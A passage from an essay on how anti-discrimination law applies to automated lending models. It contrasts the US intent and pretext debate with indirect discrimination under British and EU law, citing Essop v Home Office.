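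Critics of the rule say that intent is especially hard to prove for AI models. The FTC answers by quoting Justice Samuel Alito's remark that federal judges "have decades of experience sniffing out pretext". They do have that experience, but a pretext is a false reason given for a decision, and a lender's reason may be true. Suppose engineers supply 500 variables, the training procedure puts weight on neighbourhood, and the lender says it uses neighbourhood because it predicts default. In the neighbourhood example, that statement is true even when group alone affects repayment. A judge would find no pretext, although 70 per cent of B would still go without a loan.

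The CFPB does not really deny this. It says that if neutral policies with unequal effects escape liability under the Act, that is "a choice of Congress". This may be the correct reading of the statute, but it concedes much of the critics' practical point, because most of the harm automated models cause is likely to be unintended.

### Indirect discrimination in Britain and the European Union

British and EU law call the equivalent of disparate impact *indirect discrimination*. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a practice that applies to everyone is unlawful if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 has a similar test, in which the means must be appropriate and necessary. Neither requires proof of intent. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the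 British Supreme Court considered a test that civil servants had to pass for promotion. Ethnic-minority and older candidates passed much less often, and nobody knew why. The court held that the candidates did not have to explain why, only to show that the test put their group, and them, at a disadvantage. A borrower who could show that a credit model did the same would not have to find anything inside the model, and the lender would have to justify using it.
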